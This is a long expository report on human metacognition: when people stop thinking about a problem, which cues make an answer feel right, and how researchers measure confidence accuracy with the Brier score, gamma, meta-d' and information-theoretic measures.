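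People nevertheless pay for information of this kind. In a 1992 experiment, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine that they had passed, 54 per cent would buy the holiday, as would 57 per cent of those told to imagine that they had failed. But when the result was two days away, only 32 per cent would buy it, and 61 per cent chose to pay five dollars to keep the offer open until they knew. About 30 per cent chose to pay for a delay even when they knew the result, so some people simply wanted more time, but many seem to have paid to learn something that wouldn't have changed their choice.

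Tversky and Shafir argue that people wanted a reason for going. Passing would make the holiday a celebration and failing would make it a consolation, but before the result they had neither reason. Information can also satisfy curiosity or calm someone down, and the formula leaves those benefits out unless we add them. People who want information only to make a better decision can guard against the mistake by asking beforehand what they would do after each possible result.

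### Can anyone do the calculation?

To use the formula, a person has to estimate the chance that B is worth 160, and that estimate may be wrong. Someone who is confidently wrong can apply the formula correctly and still conclude that checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose they are 95 per cent sure that B is worth only 20. They calculate that the test is worth 3, so they won't pay 10 for it. If the true chance that B is worth 160 is 50 per cent, they have passed up an expected profit of 20.

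Deciding whether another minute's thought is worthwhile itself takes thought, and you could ask whether that thought is worthwhile too, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald avoided this regress by using approximations, such as valuing each step of thought as if the program had to act immediately afterwards. This takes little computation, but it fails when two steps are useful only together. If neither a new steel price nor a new load calculation would change the engineer's design by itself, she would value both at nothing and stop, even if the two together would have led her to a better bridge.

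Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't need to work out the formula each time. In their approach, resource-rational analysis, researchers identify the way of thinking that would serve a person best given their limited time and memory. People can learn from experience which strategies tend to work on which problems, then follow rules that take little effort and do well on average. Lowering the target over time could be one of those rules, since a long search without success is often a sign that more searching won't help.

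Researchers can test this reply most directly when they know the best strategy. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues gave 3,632 people 100 presses each to use on a series of buttons. Each button had its own unknown chance of paying a cent per press, and people could swap it for a new one at any time but could never go back. The best strategy is to leave a button as soon as it has failed as often as it has paid. A button that has paid three times out of four is worth leaving only if at least 39 presses remain, because that is enough to find and use a better one.

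People came fairly close to this strategy. They usually tried only a few buttons before settling on a good one. But they stayed too long with poor ones and gave too little weight to how many presses they had left. They even became more likely to abandon a poor button towards the end, when they had the fewest presses left to benefit from switching.

People also seem to spend longer on problems than they need to. When Ackerman offered a bonus for solving more than four analogies a minute, people took 11 seconds per analogy instead of 14. Their success rate was 66 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without the bonus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

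A defender of resource rationality could reply that going faster was tiring, and that people normally have good reason to take their time. But almost any behaviour looks rational if we assume the right hidden effort or other drawbacks, so the theory is testable only when researchers measure these separately or fix them in advance. The theory also depends on people having had a chance to learn good rules. The people pressing buttons had that chance because they saw the result of every press, whereas an engineer who settles for a design never finds out what another week of thinking would have produced.

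## What is the feeling of being right based on?

Any rule people use to decide when to stop working on a problem can only be as reliable as the confidence judgments it depends on. According to an older account of confidence, developed for memory, people directly sense how strong each memory is. Their predictions about what they will recall would then be accurate, because the same strength would produce both the feeling and the recall.

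Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, proposed that people infer how well they know something from cues, rather than having direct access to that information. Their judgement is therefore accurate only to the extent that the cues correlate with actual performance. If people hold a false belief about a cue, they will be wrong in a predictable direction.

Koriat cites an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan that is hard to reconcile with direct access. People studied related word pairs until they had recalled each one correctly twice, and unrelated pairs until they had recalled each one eight times. They expected to remember the related pairs better, but later remembered the unrelated ones better. A defender of direct access can explain a weak match between prediction and recall, because recall also depends on what happens after the judgement, but a reversal is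 much harder to explain. One person's predictions also predict moderately well what somebody else will remember, which suggests that people are partly judging the material and not their own memory of it.

Direct access is even less plausible for reasoning than for memory. Someone might be able to sense how strong a memory is, but whether 10 cents is the right price for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem depends on arithmetic, not on the state of the person's mind.

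### Three levels of cue

Ackerman sorts cues into three levels. The broadest is what people believe about themselves, such as being good with numbers or having a poor memory for detail. Proust notes that stereotypes, such as the idea that men are better at maths, can shape these beliefs. The second level is the task as a whole, including its format, the time allowed and any training. The third is the momentary experience of working on one particular problem. An engineer would use all three if she trusted a design because she believes she is good at designing bridges, the client gave her plenty of time and she found this one easy.

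People often give too little weight to features of the task. Ackerman and colleagues gave people texts to learn and problems to solve, either on paper or on a screen, with or without time pressure. Time pressure made people do worse on a screen but not on paper. It slightly lowered their confidence on both, so their confidence didn't reflect this difference. People give features of the task more weight when they judge its difficulty without attempting it. Once they have tried a problem, they tend to rely on how it felt and neglect what they know about the test.

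People can still combine the levels, even within seconds. In the 2023 study of first impressions, people's judgments of a three-word puzzle depended on both what they had been told to expect and how common its words were. Each effect remained when the researchers controlled for the other.

### Does speed make an answer feel right?

Most research on momentary experience concerns fluency, the felt ease of producing or processing an answer. Researchers usually measure it by how long the answer took. People are typically more confident in quick answers, but quick answers are also more often correct, because people solve easy problems faster and more accurately. Confidence might therefore depend on speed or on something else that distinguishes easy problems from hard ones.

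Ackerman calls this kind of evidence Method A and ranks it as the weakest of three. When confidence and success rise and fall together, a researcher can't tell what the confidence is based on. Similarly, a teacher who suspects two pupils of copying learns very little from their shared right answers, because both may have known them, but an unusual mistake they share is good evidence of copying.

Method B looks for the equivalent of that mistake, a cue that affects judgement and performance differently. Ackerman and Zalmanov (2012) gave students trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. One group typed their answers and the other chose from four options. In the multiple-choice group, quick answers were right more often than slow ones. In the group that typed, about 40 per cent of answers were right however long they took. Yet confidence fell with answering time at much the same rate in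 both groups.

The students who typed relied on a cue that didn't indicate whether they were right. Both groups also ignored a useful cue, since the multiple-choice students got more questions right but were no more confident overall. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* treats relying on invalid cues and failing to rely on valid ones as two separate sources of error.

In Method B, the problems that students answered slowly were different from those they answered quickly, so something other than slowness may have lowered their confidence. Another possible explanation is that people settle for less confidence the longer they work on a problem, as Ackerman's Diminishing Criterion Model proposes.

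In a second experiment, Ackerman and Zalmanov used three-word puzzles and analysed right and wrong answers separately. Time can't predict success within either group, because the answers in it are all right or all wrong. In both groups, people were still less confident in answers that took longer. This makes it less likely that they were simply sensing which answers were correct, but it doesn't rule out that they settled for less confidence as time passed.

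Method C provides stronger evidence because it keeps the problems the same and changes only the cue. Topolinski and Reber did this by controlling when an answer appeared. People saw an anagram, an equation or a three-word puzzle, then a possible solution, and judged whether it was correct. Ackerman and Thompson report that people accepted solutions more often when they appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, whether the solutions were right or wrong.

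A falling target can't explain this, because the experimenters set the delay and the longest was under a third of a second. The timing itself must have made the solutions seem more or less correct. But people were judging solutions they were given, and they answered yes or no instead of rating their confidence. An engineer's trust in a design she has worked on for days may depend much less on timing.

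Not every kind of ease affects the feeling of being right. The slow computer mouse in the experiment by Stewart and colleagues made little difference, and hard-to-read print seems to make none. Thompson, Turner and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues*, compared the ease of producing an answer with the ease of reading the question. They printed the same problems in fonts that were easier or harder to read. According to Ackerman, the font affected neither people's judgements nor their success, whereas slow answers felt less right and were less often correct. This was a Method C test, so differences between the problems couldn't have hidden an effect of the font. Fonts have affected people's judgements in some memory experiments, so a cue's effect may depend on the kind of task.

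Confidence also depends on how people explain their effort. Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, distinguishes effort that the material demands from effort that people choose to put in because of their goals. People are less confident when the material demands more effort and more confident when they choose to put in more, and both patterns can occur within the same task. An engineer who spent three extra days on a design might trust it less if it kept going wrong, but more if she spent them because the client was important. Time alone would then be a poor measure of how easy the work felt.

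### Cues that point the wrong way

A cue can be misleading rather than merely uninformative. The word EPISODE can be scrambled into EDISEPO, which is fairly easy to say, or IPSDEOE, which isn't. Topolinski, Bakhtiari and Erle (2016) showed people strings of letters like these, some of which had no solution, and asked for quick judgements. People judged the pronounceable strings solvable more often, whether or not they were, and expected them to take less effort. But pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve, because their letters are more difficult to rearrange.

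*Here's what we get completely wrong when we're judging the difficulty* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that even people with a lot of anagram experience made this mistake, but they correctly expected short anagrams to be easier than long ones. Topolinski and colleagues speculate that the misjudgement may add to the difficulty, because people put less effort into a problem that looks easy. Their experiments couldn't test this, because people judged the strings without solving them.

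The number of associations that come to mind, a cue psychologists call accessibility, can mislead people in a similar way. Ackerman and Beller (2017) studied this cue with three-word puzzles. They counted the compounds and two-word phrases each word forms in the language, then made sure that words with many partners were equally common in real puzzles and in random sets of three, so that the count could not be used to tell whether a solution existed.

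People judged word sets with many associations more likely to be solvable, but among the sets that had a solution, they solved these less often. A word that forms many phrases brings more wrong candidates to mind, and the solver has to reject them all. In many memory tasks, having many associations is a useful cue, because people who can recall a lot about a topic often do know the answer. People seem to rely on the same cue when they judge these puzzles, even though it doesn't work there.

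Familiarity has a similar effect. The 2023 study found that three-word puzzles made of common words seemed more solvable but were harder to solve. Markovits, Thompson and Brisson (2015) compared logic problems about nonsense, such as "If someone glebs, then they are brandup", with the same problems about everyday events, such as a cut finger bleeding. People were more confident about the everyday versions, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Ackerman and Thompson add that familiar content can make reasoning worse, because people rely on what they know about the world instead of reasoning from the premises.

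Familiarity and accessibility may work in sequence. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes a model of how people come to feel that they know something they can't recall. In the model, familiarity affects the feeling first, and accessibility affects it later, only if the question seemed familiar enough to make a search worthwhile. If the model also holds for design work, an engineer might dismiss an unfamiliar kind of bridge before finding out how much she could work out about it.

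People can use misleading cues and good ones at the same time. Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer (2008) showed people sums with patterns of dots in place of numbers and asked them to judge quickly whether each sum was correct. People were more likely to accept sums with symmetrical patterns, although symmetry had nothing to do with the arithmetic. They did no better than chance when they had 0.6 seconds. With 1.8 seconds they did better than chance but were still influenced by symmetry, so they had evidently combined some real information about the number of dots with an irrelevant impression.

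Because people combine cues in this way, testing one at a time gives an incomplete picture. *Bird's-Eye View of Cue Integration* (Ackerman, 2023) presents a method for examining several together. It compares how strongly each cue is related to people's judgements with how strongly it is related to their actual success, to show which cues people overuse and which they neglect.

### Confidence as a sign of agreement

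Koriat (2012) traced confidence to a different cue, self-consistency. On this account, people answer a question by bringing a handful of considerations to mind and choosing the answer that most of them support. They feel more confident when the considerations support that answer more consistently.

If people feel sure when their thoughts agree, then on questions where most people's thoughts favour the wrong answer, those who get it wrong will be more confident on average than those who get it right. Suppose people are asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, and each thought that occurs to them has a 70 per cent chance of favouring Sydney. Everyone has three independent thoughts and goes with the majority. About 78 per cent will wrongly answer Sydney. Of these people, 44 per cent will have had three thoughts that all agreed, compared with only 12.5 per cent of those who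 correctly answer Canberra.

Proust reports that when a question has two possible answers, the faster and more confidently someone answers, the more likely it is that most other people would choose the same answer, whether or not it is right. She attributes this to shared background knowledge. Confidence is still a useful guide where the majority tends to be right, but on a question that most people get wrong, trusting the most confident person makes a wrong answer more likely.

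The same applies to asking a colleague. If the engineer and her colleague learned from the same textbooks and worked on the same bridges, they will probably have similar thoughts. His agreement may make her much more confident while giving her little new evidence.

Self-consistency overlaps with speed, since people presumably answer faster when they aren't drawn to a different answer. But Bajšanski and colleagues found that self-consistency and the number of different answers people had considered both predicted confidence in logic problems, even after controlling for response time. Confidence was lower when people had considered more answers.

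### When is ease a good guide?

How easily an answer came is generally a sensible cue to whether it is right, despite the many examples of error. Psychologists choose or construct many of the problems in those examples precisely because the usual cues fail on them. Koriat (2008), for example, found that people remember things better when they learned them easily.

Statements that people have met before are easier to process, and so seem truer. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (2010) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out when people are justified in relying on this ease to judge whether a statement is true. It concludes that ease is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements a person has met are true.

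Ease is a useful sign of truth only if people have met true statements more often than false ones. Suppose that half of 100 statements are true, and that someone has already met 20 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones. If only those 25 feel easy, 80 per cent of the easy statements are true. If the person had met 5 true and 20 false statements instead, only 20 per cent would be true, but the feeling would be the same. People therefore need to know something about where the ease came from, and fluent text written by AI makes that harder to judge.

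In a separate article from their delayed-solution experiments, Topolinski and Reber (2010) argue that sudden insights, too, feel right because the solution abruptly becomes easy to process. The feeling is still usually a good sign, because people have these "aha" moments more often with right solutions than with wrong ones.

But people can feel right about one thing and mistakenly apply that feeling to another. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which Laukkonen and colleagues gave people 26 statements, each containing an anagram to solve within 20 seconds. An "aha" moment while solving the anagram could make people more likely to believe the statement, even when it was false. They were right to feel that they had solved the anagram, but solving it was no evidence that the statement was true.

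### Does feeling unsure require a concept of mind?

Ackerman and Thompson note that researchers widely assume people use these cues without realising it, so they feel sure or unsure but don't know where the feeling comes from. Philosophers disagree about what kind of process could produce such a feeling.

Proust holds that the feeling of being right is an evaluation of one's own mental activity that requires no concept of a mind. It depends on how the processing is going, such as how smoothly, rather than on what the thought is about. The feeling is reliable if similar processing has led to success on that kind of task before. On this view, an animal or a baby could feel unsure and act on it without being able to think "I don't know".

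The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that people work out what is in their own minds by interpreting their behavior, their situation and what they sense, much as they work out what is in other people's minds. On this view, uncertainty counts as metacognition only if someone represents it as their own state of mind. Simpler uncertainty belongs to ordinary perception, memory and learning.

Both philosophers can accept Koriat's claim that people infer their confidence from cues, so the experiments on speed and anagrams don't favour either. They disagree about whether the inference needs concepts such as knowing and believing.

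Experiments with animals and young children test more directly whether monitoring depends on understanding minds. In one, three-year-olds could accept or skip questions that tested their memory. When the researchers later made them answer every question, the children did better on the ones they had accepted. In another, three-year-olds skipped questions sensibly even though they failed the standard test of understanding that someone can believe something false. That result is hard to explain if monitoring depends on understanding minds.

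Carruthers gives the sceptics' usual answer, that simple learning about rewards is enough to explain the animals' behaviour. Le Pelley (2012) showed in computer simulations that such learning could reproduce the results of several animal experiments. Later studies made that explanation harder to defend. Proust cites recordings from rats sorting smells, in which brain cells fired according to how certain the choice was, regardless of which rewards the rats had recently received. But these recordings show only that the brain registers how reliable a choice is, and Carruthers could accept that while denying that the rat represents anything about its own mind.

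Experiments with adults show that feelings can differ from beliefs. Someone who knows the solution to an anagram will find it easy, and has to correct for this when predicting how hard it will be for a newcomer. Nussinson and Koriat (2008) found that people couldn't make this correction when they had to do two things at once. The feeling of ease seems to arise without effort, while correcting for it takes attention. This fits Proust's view, but it doesn't refute Carruthers, because interpretation could also be quick and unconscious.

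A better test would separate the chance of being right from the expected reward and from any understanding of minds. Researchers could teach children who don't yet understand false beliefs to skip hard questions in one task, then give them a very different task without rewards or feedback. If the children still skipped the questions they would have got wrong, neither reward learning nor concepts of mind would easily explain it. Carruthers's view would gain support if children never managed this until they could attribute thoughts to themselves and others.

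Even a clear result wouldn't settle the whole dispute. Carruthers could accept that the children were tracking their own chance of success and still not call it metacognition, because they weren't thinking about their minds. The two sides would then disagree only about what counts as metacognition.

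## How is the accuracy of self-judgement measured?

People act on how sure they feel, so it matters how accurate that feeling is. To measure this, researchers ask someone many questions with known answers, have them rate their confidence in each reply, and compare the ratings with which replies were correct.

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) distinguish three aspects of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Bias is a general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough. Resolution, which they call sensitivity, is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Efficiency is resolution relative to the person's skill at the task. Someone can have a strong bias and still have good resolution. For example, a nervous student may give every answer a low confidence rating but rate the right answers higher than the wrong ones.

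Different branches of psychology have their own names for these:

| Aspect | Question | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Is the person too sure, or not sure enough, on average? | Over- or underconfidence, calibration, absolute accuracy, type 2 bias |
| Resolution | Is the person surer when right than when wrong? | Metacognitive sensitivity, relative accuracy, discrimination, type 2 sensitivity |
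| Efficiency | How good is the person's resolution, given their skill? | Meta-d′/d′, M-ratio |

In these names, "type 2" means a judgement about one's own answer, as opposed to a "type 1" judgement about the world. It is unrelated to the slow Type 2 thinking of dual-process theory. "Reliability" is also ambiguous. Fleming and Lau list it as another name for resolution, some writers use it for calibration, and psychologists use it for the consistency of a test. From here on, this report uses the psychologists' meaning.

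A single overall rating can't separate bias from resolution. If someone rates their memory eight out of ten and then does badly on a memory test, they may simply dislike giving themselves low marks, or they may be unable to tell when they have forgotten something. Researchers need ratings of many individual answers to find out which.

### One set of answers, scored several ways

Suppose someone answers 20 questions, ten with 90 per cent confidence and ten with 60 per cent.

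| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 60% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Average 75% | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Their average confidence is 75 per cent and they got 60 per cent right, so they are overconfident by 15 percentage points.

An average can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose the person had said 90 per cent ten times and 50 per cent ten times, and had got seven right in each group. Average confidence and the share right would both be 70 per cent, so overconfidence would be zero, even though each confidence level was off by 20 points. To catch this, researchers plot a calibration curve, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share right up the side. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and points below it show overconfidence. In the original example both points fall below the line, because the person was right 70 per cent of the time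 when 90 per cent confident and 50 per cent of the time when 60 per cent confident.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, combines calibration and resolution in one number. For each answer, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and square it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60 per cent, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. For the 20 answers:

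**Brier score = (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) ÷ 20 = 0.255**

The three wrong answers given with 90 per cent confidence account for nearly half of this score. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.250, which is slightly better.

In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

**Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty**

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at that level. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so it is (0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.025.
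- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall. The gaps are both 0.1, so it is 0.010.
- Uncertainty is the share right times the share wrong, or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. It depends only on how many answers were right, and is largest when half of them were.

The three components give a Brier score of 0.025 − 0.010 + 0.240 = 0.255. Because uncertainty makes up so much of the total, it is unfair to compare the Brier scores of two people who took tests of different difficulty.

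If the person had said 60 per cent every time, their calibration would have been perfect and their Brier score 0.240, better than before. But nobody could have used their confidence to decide which answers to trust. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, compares such a person to a weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day. The forecasts are well calibrated, but they don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

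Gamma measures resolution alone. It depends on the order of the confidence ratings and not on their size. To calculate it, pair each of the 12 right answers with each of the 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. In 35 of them the person was surer of the right answer (7 × 5), and in 15 they were surer of the wrong one (5 × 3). In the other 46 they were equally sure of both, and these don't count towards gamma:

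**Gamma = (35 − 15) ÷ (35 + 15) = 0.40**

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence is no guide to which answers are right.

The area under the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve uses the same pairs but counts each tie as half, which gives (35 + 23) ÷ 96, or about 0.60. This is the chance that a random right answer has a higher rating than a random wrong one, if a coin toss settles ties. A value of 0.5 means no resolution and 1 means perfect resolution. The curve plots the share of right answers that count as confident against the share of wrong answers that do, at each possible cut-off for confidence. With a cut-off between 60 and 90 per cent, the person was confident in 58 per cent of their right answers and 38 per cent of their wrong ones. This gives one point on the curve, and a scale with more levels would give more.

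The next table compares the original ratings with two alternatives for the same 20 answers. In the last column, every rating of 90 per cent is changed to 70, and every rating of 60 per cent to 50.

| Measure | Says 90% or 60% | Says 60% every time | Says 70% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
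| Resolution (part of the Brier score) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Gamma | 0.40 | Undefined | 0.40 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The last column has the best Brier score. A colleague who knew the person's record could produce it without knowing anything about the questions, by reading "90 per cent" as 70 and "60 per cent" as 50. This wouldn't work for the person who always says 60 per cent, because their rating is the same whether they are right or wrong. Poor calibration is therefore easier for someone else to correct than poor resolution, as long as the person's habits stay the same.

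Twenty answers are far too few for any of these figures to be reliable. If one more of the answers at 60 per cent had been right, gamma would have fallen from 0.40 to 0.22.

### Why resolution depends on skill

Someone who guesses every answer on a test with two options per question will get about half of them right, but only by luck, so they can't tell which ones. Their resolution will be zero however good they are at judging themselves. If the questions get easier, they will guess less often, and their resolution will improve even if their self-judgement does not.

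This makes it hard to compare groups that differ in skill. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which people learn pairs of names and faces, then say whether a pair is one they studied or a new combination. Older adults may do little better than chance. Their confidence would then be a poor guide to whether their answers were right, but the cause could be poor memory rather than poor monitoring.

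Lucky guesses can distort gamma even when people score well above chance. *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* (Vuorre and Metcalfe, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary students taking a ten-question test with four options per question. Student A knows two of the answers and student B knows six, and both know exactly which ones they know. They guess the rest, and A gets two more right while B gets one more. Each lucky guess counts as a right answer with low confidence, which tends to lower gamma. A's gamma averages 0.6 and B's averages 0.9, although both have perfect insight.

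Vuorre and Metcalfe found a similar pattern in six sets of maths tests taken by school pupils and undergraduates. Students with higher scores also had better resolution. This link may reflect lucky guesses rather than weak students being less aware of what they don't know. When Vuorre and Metcalfe simulated students who differed only in knowledge, lucky guesses produced a link about as strong as the real one. In a final experiment, the link appeared on multiple-choice questions but not when students wrote their own answers.

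Guessing also distorts calibration. A student who knows none of the answers to a set of four-option questions, and rates their confidence in each answer at 0 per cent, will still get about a quarter of them right by chance. The student will therefore be scored as underconfident by about 25 percentage points.

### From d′ to the efficiency ratio

The most common way to allow for differences in skill comes from signal detection theory, which describes how people choose between two possibilities using noisy evidence. For example, someone might have to judge, hundreds of times, whether a faint pattern of stripes leans left or right.

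1. Each pattern gives the person an impression of how far it leans. The impressions vary, even for identical patterns. Those from right-leaning patterns form one bell curve and those from left-leaning patterns form another, and the two curves overlap.
2. The person says "right" whenever the impression falls on one side of a cut-off, and "left" otherwise. The mistakes come from the overlap.
3. Skill at the task is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, divided by their spread (the standard deviation). This is d′, pronounced "d prime". If the person says "right" to 77 per cent of the right-leaning patterns and 23 per cent of the left-leaning ones, d′ is about 1.5.
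4. Confidence should depend on how far the impression is from the cut-off, since a strong impression is less likely to be wrong. If the person based their ratings on exactly the same evidence as their choices, d′ and the cut-off would determine how well confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones.
5. The researcher then works backwards. Given how well this person's ratings really did separate their right and wrong answers, what d′ would an ideal rater need to do equally well? That value is meta-d′. Suppose it is 1.05.
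6. Efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, or 1.05 ÷ 1.5 = 0.7.

The person chooses correctly 77 per cent of the time, but their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal rater who is right 70 per cent of the time. A second person whose d′ and meta-d′ were both 1.05 would have a ratio of 1, because their confidence would be as informative as their skill allowed, though no more informative than the first person's.

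Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to allow this kind of comparison. Because meta-d′ and d′ are in the same units, researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′ to get a measure of efficiency that, in theory, stays the same when a task gets easier. They can then compare someone's efficiency in a memory task with their efficiency in a visual one, or compare patients with healthy volunteers, without first matching performance.

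Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that people lose 30 per cent of the evidence behind their choice when they rate their confidence. But a person who has all the evidence can produce the same ratio by, for example, using the rating scale inconsistently, calling the same strength of impression "fairly sure" on one trial and "very sure" on the next. The ratio can also rise above 1, for instance when people notice a slip just after answering and lower their confidence, because the rating then draws on evidence the choice didn't.

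### Testing the measures

A good measure should give a worse score when a person's confidence ratings get worse, the same score when only their skill changes, and similar scores when the same person is tested on different occasions. Rahnev (2025) checked 17 measures for these properties in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*.

Five of the measures Rahnev tested make no adjustment for skill: gamma, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, meta-d′, the ordinary correlation between confidence and accuracy, and the gap between average confidence in right and wrong answers. Rahnev also tested two adjusted versions of each. One divides the result by the value signal detection theory predicts for someone with that level of skill, and the other subtracts the predicted value. The remaining two measures come from mathematical models of how random error gets into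 confidence ratings.

The data came from six experiments in the public Confidence Database. All six used visual tasks with two options. In one, 70 people each looked at 3,000 grids of letters over six days and judged whether each grid had more Xs or Os.

To test whether the measures fall when confidence ratings get worse, Rahnev altered a small share of each person's ratings. He lowered the rating by one point if the answer was right and raised it by one point if the answer was wrong. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In the letter experiment, average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2 per cent of the ratings and to 0.72 when he altered 6 per cent.

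Such a fall is easier to notice with more data. When each score came from 400 answers, altering 2 per cent of them lowered the typical measure by about as much as it normally varies between batches of answers. With 50 answers, the fall was only a third of the normal variation. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, so researchers probably can't overcome this noise with a better formula.

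A measure that passes this test responds to the quality of the ratings, but it may also respond to other things. All five unadjusted measures rose as the task got easier, by 1.3 to 3 standard deviations on average. Division removed most of this effect but slightly overcorrected, so people appeared a little less efficient on easy tasks. Subtraction overcorrected more, and Rahnev advises against it.

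Most of the measures also changed with average confidence. When Rahnev recoded the ratings in his data to be higher, the area under the type 2 ROC curve rose and gamma fell, and both effects were moderate. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ changed less. Fleming and Lau preferred the area under the curve to gamma partly because, in theory, it shouldn't depend on whether someone prefers high or low ratings.

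Rahnev tested how consistent each person's scores were within a set of answers and across days. Scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered answers agreed closely with 100 answers, with an average correlation of 0.86, but the correlation dropped to 0.42 with 50. Scores from different days agreed much less. The efficiency ratio's day-to-day reliability was only 0.42 even with 400 answers per score, and 0.16 with 50. The unadjusted measures were more reliable, but possibly only because skill at the task is itself fairly stable.

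Average confidence was the exception, with a day-to-day reliability above 0.86 no matter how few answers Rahnev used. Someone who is generally confident on Monday will probably be confident on Thursday, but their efficiency on Monday only weakly predicts their efficiency on Thursday. These day-to-day results come from one experiment on one task, so they need repeating. If they replicate, a single session is a poor basis for judging who is better at self-monitoring.

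Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already reached similar conclusions from a much larger sample of 6,912 participants. He concluded that no current measure was independent of skill. The ratio did much better than subtraction, falling only slightly as skill rose, but it produced some unrealistic results. Among people who had given at least 400 answers, 2.4 per cent had a negative ratio and 4 per cent had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 answers per person, 10 per cent of the ratios were above 1.5. These results occur because the ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, which magnifies errors when d′ is small. If d′ is only 0.2, an error of 0.2 in meta-d′ changes the ratio by 1.

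Guggenmos found weaker agreement than Rahnev between two halves of the same person's data. With fewer than 400 answers in each half, the correlation for the ratio was 0.6 or lower. Rahnev attributes the difference to the mix of tasks and conditions in Guggenmos's larger collection, since his own analysis used a few long experiments and took one difficulty level at a time. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 answers and tasks that people get right about 80 per cent of the time. In his simulations, 400 to 600 answers gave a correlation of about 0.8 at that accuracy, but only 0.4 when people were right 60 per cent of the time.

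Experimenters sometimes try to control for skill by making the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones, until everyone succeeds equally often. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, explain that this can backfire because each person gets a mixture of easy and hard questions and can use the difficulty as a cue. Anyone who is sure on the easy questions and unsure on the hard ones will score well on self-judgement, even if they notice nothing else about their performance.

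Ordinary tests of knowledge or reasoning also mix easy and hard questions, so what looks like self-knowledge on these tests may partly be knowledge of which questions are hard for everybody. The source of the resolution doesn't matter for many practical purposes, but it matters to psychologists studying monitoring.

### Measures that don't assume bell curves

Meta-d′ relies on the two bell curves, which fit judgements about faint stripes reasonably well but fit answers to general knowledge questions poorly. People often either know a fact or don't, so their confidence can be very high or very low with little in between.

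Dayan proposed a measure called meta-I, which needs no assumption about how the evidence is distributed. It measures how much knowing someone's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether they are right. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Before looking at confidence, each of the 20 answers above has a 60 per cent chance of being right, so its uncertainty is 0.971 bits. The uncertainty is 0.881 bits for the answers given with 90 per cent confidence, because 70 per cent of them were right, and 1 bit for those given with 60 per cent confidence, because half of them were right. The average is 0.941 bits, so knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.030 bits, or about 3 per cent of the original amount.

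One volunteer in Dayan's data did better. This person judged the tilt of striped patterns 998 times and was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 99 per cent of the time when more confident and 76 per cent when less confident. Their confidence removed 0.094 of the 0.593 bits of uncertainty about whether they were right, or about 16 per cent.

Meta-I measures how closely confidence and accuracy are related, but not whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. If the person with 20 answers had been right seven times out of ten at 60 per cent confidence and five times out of ten at 90 per cent, gamma would be −0.40, but meta-I would still be 0.030 bits. Anyone using meta-I should therefore check the direction of the relationship as well.

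Meyen, Göppert and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, turned this into a scale from 0 to 1 by calculating the least and the most that confidence could reveal at a given level of accuracy. For example, two people might each get 70 per cent right on questions with two options. One is equally sure of every answer and scores 0. The other knows the answer for certain 40 per cent of the time, guesses the rest and can tell which is which. That person scores 1, because no pattern of confidence could be more informative at that level of accuracy. The person with 20 answers would score about 0.18 on this scale if each of their questions had two equally likely options.

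The scale is easy to interpret, and Meyen and colleagues extend its mathematics to questions with more than two options. But they calculate a person's score from how often answers at each confidence level are right, without using the number the person stated. Someone who says 99 per cent whenever they should say 70 scores no worse for it, so calibration needs a separate check.

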